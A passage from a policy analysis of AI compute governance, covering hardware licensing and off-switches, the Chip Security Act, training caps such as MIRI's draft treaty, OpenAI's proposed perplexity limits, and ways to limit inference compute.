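| Remote slowdown or shutdown | Needs research; speculative politically | Firmware or new chips |
| Export controls | Ready | Nothing |
| Compute licensing | Ready as a reporting rule; hardware version needs research | Nothing for reports, new chips for enforcement |
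| Supply-chain controls | Ready in part; near-term in full | Nothing |

Nine of the 20 mechanisms require no change to the chips, and these include every mechanism rated as ready without qualification. The mechanisms that would count operations securely or stop a chip all need research. Some ratings deserve caution. The paper rates know-your-customer checks as near-term but later lists them among mechanisms that regulators can already deploy. Its rating of workload classification relies on the 2022 experiment that did not separate training from inference.

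Petrie was more optimistic about firmware, estimating in 2024 that a first version would take three months to develop and a more robust version six. This is compatible with the taxonomy, which also rates licences that build on existing security features as near-term. The research the taxonomy calls for concerns owners with the money and skill to attack the hardware.

The taxonomy cites an estimate that chip companies need 18 months to 4 years to develop built-in mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would come into use 4 years after that. If work began in January 2027, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can impose such features most easily while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. The taxonomy forecasts that this concentration will last until about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one.

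Several proposed treaties already rely on the less mature mechanisms. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include limits on links, four include off-switches and three include licensing through firmware.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

US policy has so far focused on where chips are. A location check can show that a chip has left Malaysia for China, but it doesn't count the chip's operations or make its permission to run expire.

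The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to stop chip smuggling. A House committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 in March 2026. That version doesn't require chips to have location tracking or remote shutdown, and it accepts some existing business practices as security mechanisms, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill also contained the act by November.

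Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the final defence bill. The act had not yet become law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the committee's text of the bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as a periodic audit. A separate rule would require reports to BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of prohibited countries, including when there are signs of tampering.

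The department would also have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and two more to require any it considered appropriate. If the act passes in December 2026, the basic requirement could come as late as December 2027 and any stronger one as late as December 2030. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the text requires only "periodic" audits, because an owner who knows the date can move chips back before the inspector arrives. The objection is reasonable, but the department could choose surprise inspections.

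The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Soon afterwards, NVIDIA announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign cloud companies. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA gave no start date, and cites an estimate from the research centre CSET that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. To reach that accuracy, the servers would have to time a message and its reply to within about a third of a millisecond. A 32-kilometre error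 would not stop the checks from distinguishing Malaysia from China.

Fleet Intelligence also measures use, but it doesn't count that use against an allowance. To use location checks for enforcement, a manufacturer would have to add "region locking", which disables a chip whose location cannot be verified. Region locking would still limit only where the chip works, not how much computation it does.

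### Breaking the chip or stealing the key

Anyone who owns a chip can attack it physically. An attacker may learn a secret key by measuring the chip's power draw, or disturb the voltage while the chip checks a licence. A government laboratory could rewire individual circuits. The H100's security features protect cloud customers from one another, but according to RAND they do not protect the GPU itself from physical attack.

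*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that a licence is useful if breaking it costs more than complying, or leaves traces that an inspector can find. If altering each chip takes an hour, altering 38,000 H100s would take 19 people a year. If an owner has altered 5 per cent of the chips in a data centre and the damage is visible, an inspector who opens 100 chips at random has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that was altered.

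If the firmware has a flaw, an attack that exploits it on one chip works on every chip with the same version, with almost no extra effort. The manufacturer can publish a fix, but an owner who is already running chips without licences has no reason to install it. A state could also have a backdoor built into a whole production run.

A stolen key is worse than a broken chip because a thief with the regulator's private key can issue valid licences for any chip. The manufacturer's key is just as sensitive because someone could use it to sign firmware that has no meter. Petrie proposes that several regulators, or two thirds of an approved group, sign each licence. If the licensing is in firmware, the manufacturer can respond to a theft by replacing the public key through an update, at least on chips whose owners cooperate. The embedded off-switches have their public keys fixed in the circuit,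 so they would keep accepting forged licences unless the designers had included a way to switch to another key.

### Chips already sold

Licensing only new chips would leave a large stock of existing chips outside the system. At 34 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 2 × 10²⁹ operations a year, enough for 2,000 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

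Firmware licensing would reach some old chips. If governments cannot compel owners to install the update, Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier access to future chips. These incentives would work best on large companies that plan to keep buying chips, and worst on smugglers. Koopmanschap and Barten would move chips without suitable security features into monitored buildings, where inspectors can measure power and network traffic from outside the chip and, as a last resort, cut the electricity. This approach does not require changing the chips, but it works only on those that inspectors have found.

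### Outages and foreign control

A chip that stops by default also stops when a technical fault prevents the regulator from issuing new licences. In Petrie's basic design, a chip loses the rest of its current licence when it loses power, so a power cut at the whole site would waste 38,000 licences at once, and the cluster would stay idle after power returned unless each chip had a spare. Spare licences and a slow mode after expiry would make outages less harmful, but each extra week of spares is another week in which the regulator cannot stop a dangerous run. A service with millions of users could serve only a small fraction of them in slow mode, which runs at 1 per cent of normal speed.

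NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* opposes any built-in way to disable GPUs remotely. It calls such features a gift to hackers and points out that GPUs are also used in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, NVIDIA published the piece in English and Chinese after Chinese regulators had questioned the company about possible tracking in its H20 chips. Regulators could avoid much of the risk to hospitals and airports by licensing only the accelerators in large data centres, but an attacker who interrupted licensing there could still do great damage.

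Other countries fear that the United States could use licences to switch off their data centres in a dispute. Offline licensing is less abrupt than a remote switch because the issuer can only refuse the next licence. A country could ask for a year's licences in advance to protect itself from sudden pressure, but nobody could then enforce a limit during that year. The flexHEG designers suggest requiring approval from all or most of a group of governments. That might reassure the group's members, but other countries would still depend on foreign governments. A country that considers the risk too high can use chips without licensing, and a strict regime could encourage it to develop its own.

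Whoever issues licences could abuse the power at home, for example by favouring established companies, demanding trade secrets in applications or cutting off political opponents. Petrie would let chip makers distribute licences but not decide who gets them, because they have commercial interests. Requiring several signatures prevents one corrupt official from granting a licence alone. It gives less protection against wrongful refusals, because each signatory has a veto if every signature is necessary. A developer would need a right of appeal, with a decision before its chips' licences run out.

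## Caps on training

Licences, leases and meters can enforce a limit on training, but someone first has to decide which quantity to limit and how much to allow. A cap can apply to the speed of a cluster, the operations in one run, the length of a run, a developer's total computation in a year, or the electricity a site draws.

### Five quantities to cap

The table shows how a developer could stay within each kind of cap and still use at least 10²⁶ operations on one model. The figures are based on an assumed 40 per cent utilisation with 8-bit numbers.

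| Quantity | Example of a cap | How a developer could still perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the cluster | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in actual use | Train for 116 days |
| Operations per run | Just under 10²⁶ | Classify part of the work as something else, such as experiments |
| Length of a run | 30 days | Use 20,000 Blackwell Ultras |
| A developer's yearly total | 10²⁷ operations | Spend a tenth of the total on one model |
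| Electrical power | 20 megawatts per site | Train for 81 days on Blackwell Ultras |

Caps on training speed and duration work best together, because multiplying the two gives the maximum number of operations. A cluster limited to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 30 days of training per model (about 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds) can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations on each model.

A cap on a developer's total yearly compute is the easiest kind to check against a cloud company's bills, because nobody has to separate training from other work. But it only loosely limits the compute used to train the largest model. If a developer divided its compute as OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, a yearly cap of 10²⁷ operations would leave about 7 × 10²⁵ for final training runs. If the developer stopped running experiments and serving customers, it could use all 10²⁷ to train one model. A run that spanned two calendar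 years could use compute from both years' caps.

Power use is easy to measure, but a cap on it allows more computation as chips improve. A 20-megawatt site would take 102 days to perform 10²⁶ operations on H100s, 81 days on Blackwell Ultras and 21 days on Rubin chips. A developer could also train across several sites, each below the cap.

A cap on operations per run comes closest to limiting the model itself. It also depends most on the counting rules, such as whether operations used to generate synthetic data count toward the cap.

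### MIRI's draft agreement

Miotti and Wasil proposed a global cap in 2023, and Aguirre proposed limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). MIRI has drafted a treaty as part of the same plan as its rule on registering chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely, which they think could take decades.

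| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from special exceptions |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned, apart from special exceptions |

The main cap is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly three times the cap, and Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times the cap. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same number of operations. They compare the cap to the limits in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which were so far below existing fleets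 that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships.

The separate limit of 10²³ applies to further training of models that already exist. Many developers have published their models, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could stop anyone from improving them much through more training.

Before a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government reports the plan to a new international body, the Coalition Technical Body. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site then check that the code uses only methods from an approved list, and both have to agree in writing before training starts. During the run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

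The draft counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number at 16 bits, whichever is higher. A developer therefore cannot halve its count by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit operations. A 32-bit operation does more work, so it counts as two.

The technical body could allow larger runs for activities it considers safe, such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee it, and either country could veto the council's decisions. The technical body's director could change the caps immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Countries could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, take direct action to disrupt a project.

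Giving each country's inspector a veto makes it hard for either country to weaken the cap alone, but it also lets each block the other's harmless research. A developer would have to show its code and data to people working for a rival government, although under the draft they would be supervised and forbidden to take copies away. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to agree to any of this.

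### Sixteen H100s for five years

Inspectors cannot watch every computer, so the draft treaty requires monitoring only for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, or about six Blackwell Ultras. It relies on smaller clusters being too slow for a forbidden training run to be practical.

At 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, 16 H100s perform 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years

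The speed limit alone makes the run take a long time but does not prevent it. The duration depends on the number format and utilisation.

| Training time on 16 H100s | 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.9 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| 1 year | 2.0 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| 2 years | 4.0 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 years | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

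With 8-bit numbers, a secret run of two years, the longest in MIRI's later simulation, would just reach the main cap.

The lower limits are less secure. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10²² operations in about a week, which is consistent with 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation. At 16 bits and 40 per cent, it would take 18 days. Either way, a small group could pass the approval threshold without anyone noticing. It could also train a published model for a further 10²³ operations in 73 days, or in six months on the slower assumptions. The limit on improving existing models is therefore much easier to break in secret than the limit on training new ones.

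A legal time limit would help only if somebody could enforce it, for example with chip licences that expire. Without enforcement, an unmonitored cluster can run until its owner stops it or the hardware wears out.

### Bills in the US Congress

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI in the United States (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules (Scripps News, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). After that, companies would need a federal charter to build advanced AI and federal approval to release it. They would have to give regulators full access to their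 systems, staff and facilities.

Anyone who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. A company could lose its charter and have to hand over its technology for destruction. Sanders took these penalties from laws against building nuclear weapons without authority.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines the systems it bans by what they can do. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the overthrow of the US government. This definition addresses the danger directly, but a developer cannot be sure before training whether its model will meet it. A pause on "advanced" AI needs a test that people can apply in advance, and a limit on the number of operations is one candidate. If the limit were the EU's threshold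 of 10²⁵ operations, 10,000 Blackwell Ultras would reach it in about six days.

Another bill, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, would restrict new and upgraded AI data centres. They would not be allowed to raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment, and local people could reject them, according to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). They would also have to use union labour and could not receive federal subsidies. The bill addresses concerns well beyond the training of dangerous models. For example, the findings that open the Senate version, S. 4214, include predictions by technology executives that machines will replace workers (U.S. Congress).

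Stopping construction would slow the growth of compute but would not cap any training run. Developers could keep training large models at existing sites such as Colossus 1. How much growth slowed would depend largely on whether replacing chips counted as an upgrade, since newer chips do more computation with the same power.

The Sanders and Casar bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI. If he vetoed the bill, an override would take two thirds of both chambers, or 290 and 67 votes if every member votes, so even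 a united Democratic Party would need many Republican votes.

### Whether compute measures danger

Training compute is easier to measure than danger, but the two do not always rise together. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that scaling laws describe a model's prediction error, but practical abilities can appear suddenly. During the development of GPT-3, early models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from tests that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Even if they are right, regulators still have reason to worry, because a small improvement in a model could turn a failed cyberattack that does no damage into a successful one.

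Training compute can also overstate a model's danger. A weather model may need a great deal of compute and pose little threat, while a specialised biological model may need much less and pose more. MIRI's draft makes exceptions for medical technology and self-driving cars to allow for low-risk models that need a lot of compute. It would leave the biological model unsupervised if training took fewer than 10²² operations.

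Scher and colleagues agree that a limit on abilities would be better. They chose compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and a ban on training comes too late once a dangerous model exists. This is the best argument for using compute, and it holds even if compute doesn't measure danger accurately.

Capping training compute means accepting that the cap will block some harmless models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny. Under that approach, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold loses some time on an evaluation, whereas a cap would stop anyone from training the model at all. A cap therefore needs a better system of exceptions than a reporting threshold does, and stronger evidence that large runs are dangerous.

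### Two years of better algorithms

A fixed cap on operations becomes looser every year as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, as does MIRI's later paper on distributed training. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year.

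The next table applies these rates, and a much faster rate of 16 times a year, to a cap of 10²⁴ operations. The third column shows how far a regulator would have to lower the cap after two years to allow only the original level of ability.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after two years | Cap needed for the original level | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 6.3-fold | 1.6 × 10²³ | 288 days |
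| 3 times | 9-fold | 1.1 × 10²³ | 203 days |
| 16 times | 256-fold | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 7 days |

At the slower rates, a regulator could keep up by lowering the cap every few months. At 16 times a year, the new cap would be below the level at which MIRI's draft requires any approval, and a cluster too small for monitoring could reach that cap in a week. Smaller clusters would also become dangerous, so to give the same protection after two years, a monitoring limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about two H100s at 3 times a year, and to a sixteenth of one H100 at 16 times. At the lowest limit, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

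Nobody knows how fast algorithms would improve under a cap. The past estimates come from a period when developers could train ever larger models. A cap might slow the search for better algorithms by ruling out large experiments, or speed it up because better algorithms would be the only legal way to improve models. Algorithms can also improve suddenly, which an average doesn't show. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the average rate.

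Besides capping training, MIRI's draft agreement would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence and let developers use only approved methods in training runs above 10²² operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. These restrictions would slow the rate at which better methods weaken the cap, but they would also control what scientists may study. Without them, a cap would be effective for a few years at most, unless the authority that runs it keeps lowering it.

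### The chips that remain

A cap on training leaves the chips in place, so a country that abandons the agreement can quickly go far beyond the cap. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site of Rubin chips could reach a cap of 10²⁴ operations in about an hour and 10²⁶ operations in about four days. If algorithms had also become nine times more efficient during two years under the cap, a run of 10²⁶ operations would be equivalent to using 900 times as much compute as the cap had allowed at the start.

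A country could not produce a working model as fast as those figures suggest, since it would also need data, tested software and staff with recent experience of large runs. But the figures show how little warning other countries might get. If governments instead destroyed the chips and dismantled the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, according to Scher and colleagues.

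Proposals to cap training leave the chips in place because people use them to run existing models. As a safeguard, the proposals would move large clusters into declared buildings, where other countries can watch them and, if necessary, disable them. If a government breaks the rules, this helps only if the other countries are ready to act within days.

The same problem arises when governments lift a cap by agreement. Factories may have kept making chips for years, so developers could jump to much larger models. Governments could avoid this by raising the cap in steps and testing the new models after each one. Tripling the cap each time would raise it from 10²⁴ to more than 10²⁶ operations in five steps. A developer would still have the hardware to skip a step, so inspections would have to continue until the last step is complete.

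### Who gains from a cap

Established companies could benefit from a cap because they already have models that exceed it. Under MIRI's draft, the owner of such a model could keep selling access to it, while a new competitor could not legally train one as large. The competitor could use a published model instead, but could train it further with no more than 10²³ operations.

Defenders of compute thresholds argue that high thresholds spare small companies and universities, which cannot afford such large runs. That is true at 10²⁶ operations, because renting H100s for a run of that size costs more than $100 million. A run of 10²⁴ operations costs only $1 million to $2 million, so MIRI's cap would also stop many small developers.

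A higher cap, set just above the largest existing models, would stop only the leaders, and everyone else could catch up. That would give the leaders a commercial reason to oppose it. They would have a reason to support it if it also came with expensive paperwork that smaller rivals could not afford.

Agreements between companies also raise antitrust concerns. In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, objected to suspending antitrust law so that they could form a cartel. He wrote that the two companies nearly had a monopoly on frontier AI and needed nobody's permission to slow down, according to World Journal's *參院擬賦權政府 監管AI「注意義務」、承諾採取措施防災*. Two companies slowing down together would not stop a third from continuing, but Sacks is right that a developer can stop its own training without a change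 in the law.

### Developers' own pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and again in September. The company chose what to stop and could choose when to restart, because nobody outside it had imposed a cap.

Leading developers had made similar promises before. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Meta and OpenAI committed to stop development if they could no longer operate their technology safely, and Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause or delay new models that outpaced its safeguards. The office says none of the three took meaningful steps to keep its word. OpenAI's pauses are evidence against that claim, but they do not show that the company would accept a long interruption that let competitors overtake it.

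A developer's own pause can be quicker than a treaty and much more precise, because the developer knows which run it is worried about. But like a time limit in the developer's own scheduler, the pause lasts only as long as the developer wants, and commercial pressure pushes the developer to end it. Shares in AI companies fell around the world after industry leaders called for a slowdown in September. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Anthropic wrote in its investor documents that the call to "pace the frontier" did not describe its own plans for developing or releasing models.

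### Pachocki's limit on prediction error

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would not exceed a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a starting date, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea.

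To measure perplexity, a tester gives the model a text that was not in its training data. At each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the tester notes the probability p that it gave to the one that actually follows. For N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

If a model gives the correct tokens in a two-token text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 2.08) ÷ 2, or about 1.39. Its perplexity is e^1.39, or 4, the same as if it had treated four tokens as equally likely at each step. A model that gave the correct tokens higher probabilities would have a lower perplexity.

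OpenAI published scores for its own models on a fixed sample of the company's code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The last column assumes natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Model or ability | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4, which could usefully reason step by step | 40% |
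| 0.76 | A model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68–0.70 | Unknown new abilities that Pachocki expects | 50–51% |

Pachocki wants the industry to set a first limit, specify what developers must achieve before exceeding it, and later set further limits. One possible condition is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He considers the limits urgent because AI could help produce a rush of improvements in pre-training as soon as 2027.

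The main advantage of a perplexity limit over a FLOP cap is that better algorithms do not weaken it in the same way. If a developer learns to reach a score of 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, a FLOP cap lets it continue training well past that score, but a perplexity limit of 0.70 still stops it there. For this reason, a staff member at the research organisation METR, writing in a personal capacity, called perplexity a better basis for a cap than compute alone.

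Perplexity measures pre-training but misses the gains from reinforcement learning and from letting a model reason for longer, as Pachocki acknowledges. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit just below those scores would have allowed nearly all of the progress between the two models. Any agreement would need a second measure for abilities that developers add after pre-training.

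Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, with a total loss of 200 nats. If one splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the loss by the number of bytes instead, and converting nats to bits, gives both models 0.29 bits per byte. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested this measure. Microsoft could already report a comparable score of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, because the model uses OpenAI's tokeniser and Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test data.

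The choice of test data also matters, because a developer that wants to stay within a limit has a reason to score badly. If the test consists of computer code, the developer could leave some code out of pre-training and teach it to the model later. Google DeepMind researchers warn that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

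Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model, and Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's warning that small gains will mean larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38 per cent of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only 13 per cent if it is 0.3. Developers would have to choose how far apart to set successive limits without knowing where the floor is.

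A perplexity limit would also need different inspectors from a compute cap. A cloud company can count a customer's chips and hours, but it cannot calculate perplexity without access to the model's predictions. The developer would have to test each checkpoint and stop training when perplexity reached the limit, and an independent tester would have to confirm the result. A compute cap could back up the perplexity limit, because an outsider can check compute even when the developer refuses to cooperate.

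## Limits on running models

Inference continues after training ends, for as long as people use the model. A cap on training doesn't limit how many copies of a finished model a company runs, how fast they run or how long each one works on a problem. Ansari (2026), who assesses 20 ways of governing inference in *Beyond Training*, points out that the compute thresholds in existing rules don't cover it either.

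*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a trade-off between the number of copies of a model a developer can run and the compute each copy uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that the chips used to train a frontier model can then run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much compute to perform well, the chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks. A limit on total inference compute would therefore make a company choose between doing more tasks and using more compute on each.

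### How extra inference raises ability

A model can perform better, sometimes much better, when it uses extra inference to reason for longer, check its work or make several attempts. The final version of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves, but only 3,055 when it played without searching. The best human players have ratings in the low 3,000s.

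Ord cites research on language models in which a tenfold increase in inference improved performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training. If that rate held over four tenfold increases, 10,000 times as much inference would improve performance as much as 81 to 10,000 times as much pre-training. In Ord's example, which falls in this range, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times as much inference might perform like one trained with 10²⁷.

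MIRI's draft treaty sets its main training cap at 10²⁴ operations. A group could obey this cap and still get far better results on a few important tasks by using much more compute for inference. A gain that large is not guaranteed, because performance often stops improving after inference compute has grown by a few factors of ten, and getting past that point takes substantial research.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have since measured the effect on newer models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, including both the text a model reads and the text it writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives these results.

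| Tasks | Effect of a larger budget |
|---|---|
| AISI's short cybersecurity tasks | Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with 10 million tokens or more |
| A simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours | No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens |
| Software engineering | Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% |
| Medical questions | No further gain beyond the usual budget |

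AISI also estimates the length of cybersecurity task, measured in human working time, that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time. That length is about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do. The performance of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

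The gains from a larger budget are greatest where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and they vary between models. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model barely improved on a set of hacking tasks when given a much larger budget.

### Twenty thousand agents on 1,000 chips

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. To see how many agents a cluster can run, take a model with 100 billion active parameters. It needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token. With 16-bit numbers and 20 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s perform:

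1,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.2 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

Dividing by 2 × 10¹¹ gives about a million tokens a second. If each agent generates 50 tokens a second, the cluster can run about 20,000 agents.

At this rate, the cluster would take 16 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a threshold designed for training would rarely apply to it. After training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, 38,000 H100s could run about 750,000 of these agents.

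The actual number is often lower because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. To generate a token, they must read all the active parameters, which take up 200 gigabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory and can read about 26.8 terabytes a second, so it can read the parameters at most 134 times a second. If it ran only one agent, it would generate at most 134 tokens a second and use little of its arithmetic capacity.

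Operators therefore run many agents together, so that each reading of the parameters produces one token for every agent. Running 20,000 agents on 125 servers requires each server to handle 160. But the server must also store a record, called the key-value cache, of the text each agent has read and written, and read it again for every token.

Suppose the cache takes up 10 gigabytes per agent, and the model has no parameters beyond the 100 billion. Each server then has room for 44 agents, so the whole cluster can run 5,500. The server must read all 640 gigabytes for each round of tokens, which takes 24 milliseconds, so each agent generates about 42 tokens a second. The cluster's total falls from a million tokens a second to about 230,000.

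The same 1,000 chips might therefore run 5,500 agents or 20,000, depending on the tasks and the software. A regulator that limits chips can calculate the most agents a company could run, but not how many it is actually running. The company can also use better software to run more agents without exceeding the limit.

### Five possible limits

| Limit | What it restricts | Who could enforce it | Existing form |
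|---|---|---|---|
| Chips assigned to one model | Number of copies | Cloud company, or the operator's own scheduler | Scheduler quotas |
| Tokens per customer | Each customer's use | Company that sells access to the model | Commercial rate limits |
| Budget per task | Compute spent on one problem | Whoever runs the agent | Spending limits and reasoning settings |
| Running time of an agent | Length of one continuous run | Whoever controls the machine that runs the agent | Job deadlines in schedulers |
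| Speed of inference | Combined speed of a connected system | Governments, through chip makers | None |

A cloud company can limit the number of chips running a model without seeing the model's inputs or outputs. However, it has to know which chips are running which model, and the customer normally decides that. A cap on all of a customer's chips would be easier to enforce, but it would also restrict training and experiments.

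Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which sell access to models, already report the tokens used for each request and limit how many a customer can use per minute, according to Ansari. In May 2026, Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and Tier 4 allowed 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, processing that much input each minute would occupy about half an H100 in the lowest tier and about 170 H100s in Tier 4, assuming 20 per cent utilisation.

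The companies use these limits to bill customers, prevent abuse and share out capacity. Ansari proposes that regulators use them too, since lowering a quota reduces inference without requiring new equipment. One problem is that a customer can open several accounts, just as a developer can split a training run. Another is that customers get higher limits by spending more. OpenAI's paid tiers, for example, start after payments of $5 to $1,000. A regulator would have to tie higher limits to something more relevant to safety, such as checks on the customer's identity and purpose.

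Governments would have to choose to extend know-your-customer rules to these customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* excludes companies that sell access to ready-made models from its definition of a compute provider, but says its measures could help governments that wanted to regulate those companies.

A budget per task would directly limit the gains from extra inference but is difficult to impose from outside. The company selling access receives separate requests and may not know which belong to the same task, especially if the customer also buys from other companies. Customers set the existing controls themselves. Anthropic lets them limit spending for each workspace, and Google lets them choose among four levels of reasoning for its Gemini 3 models.

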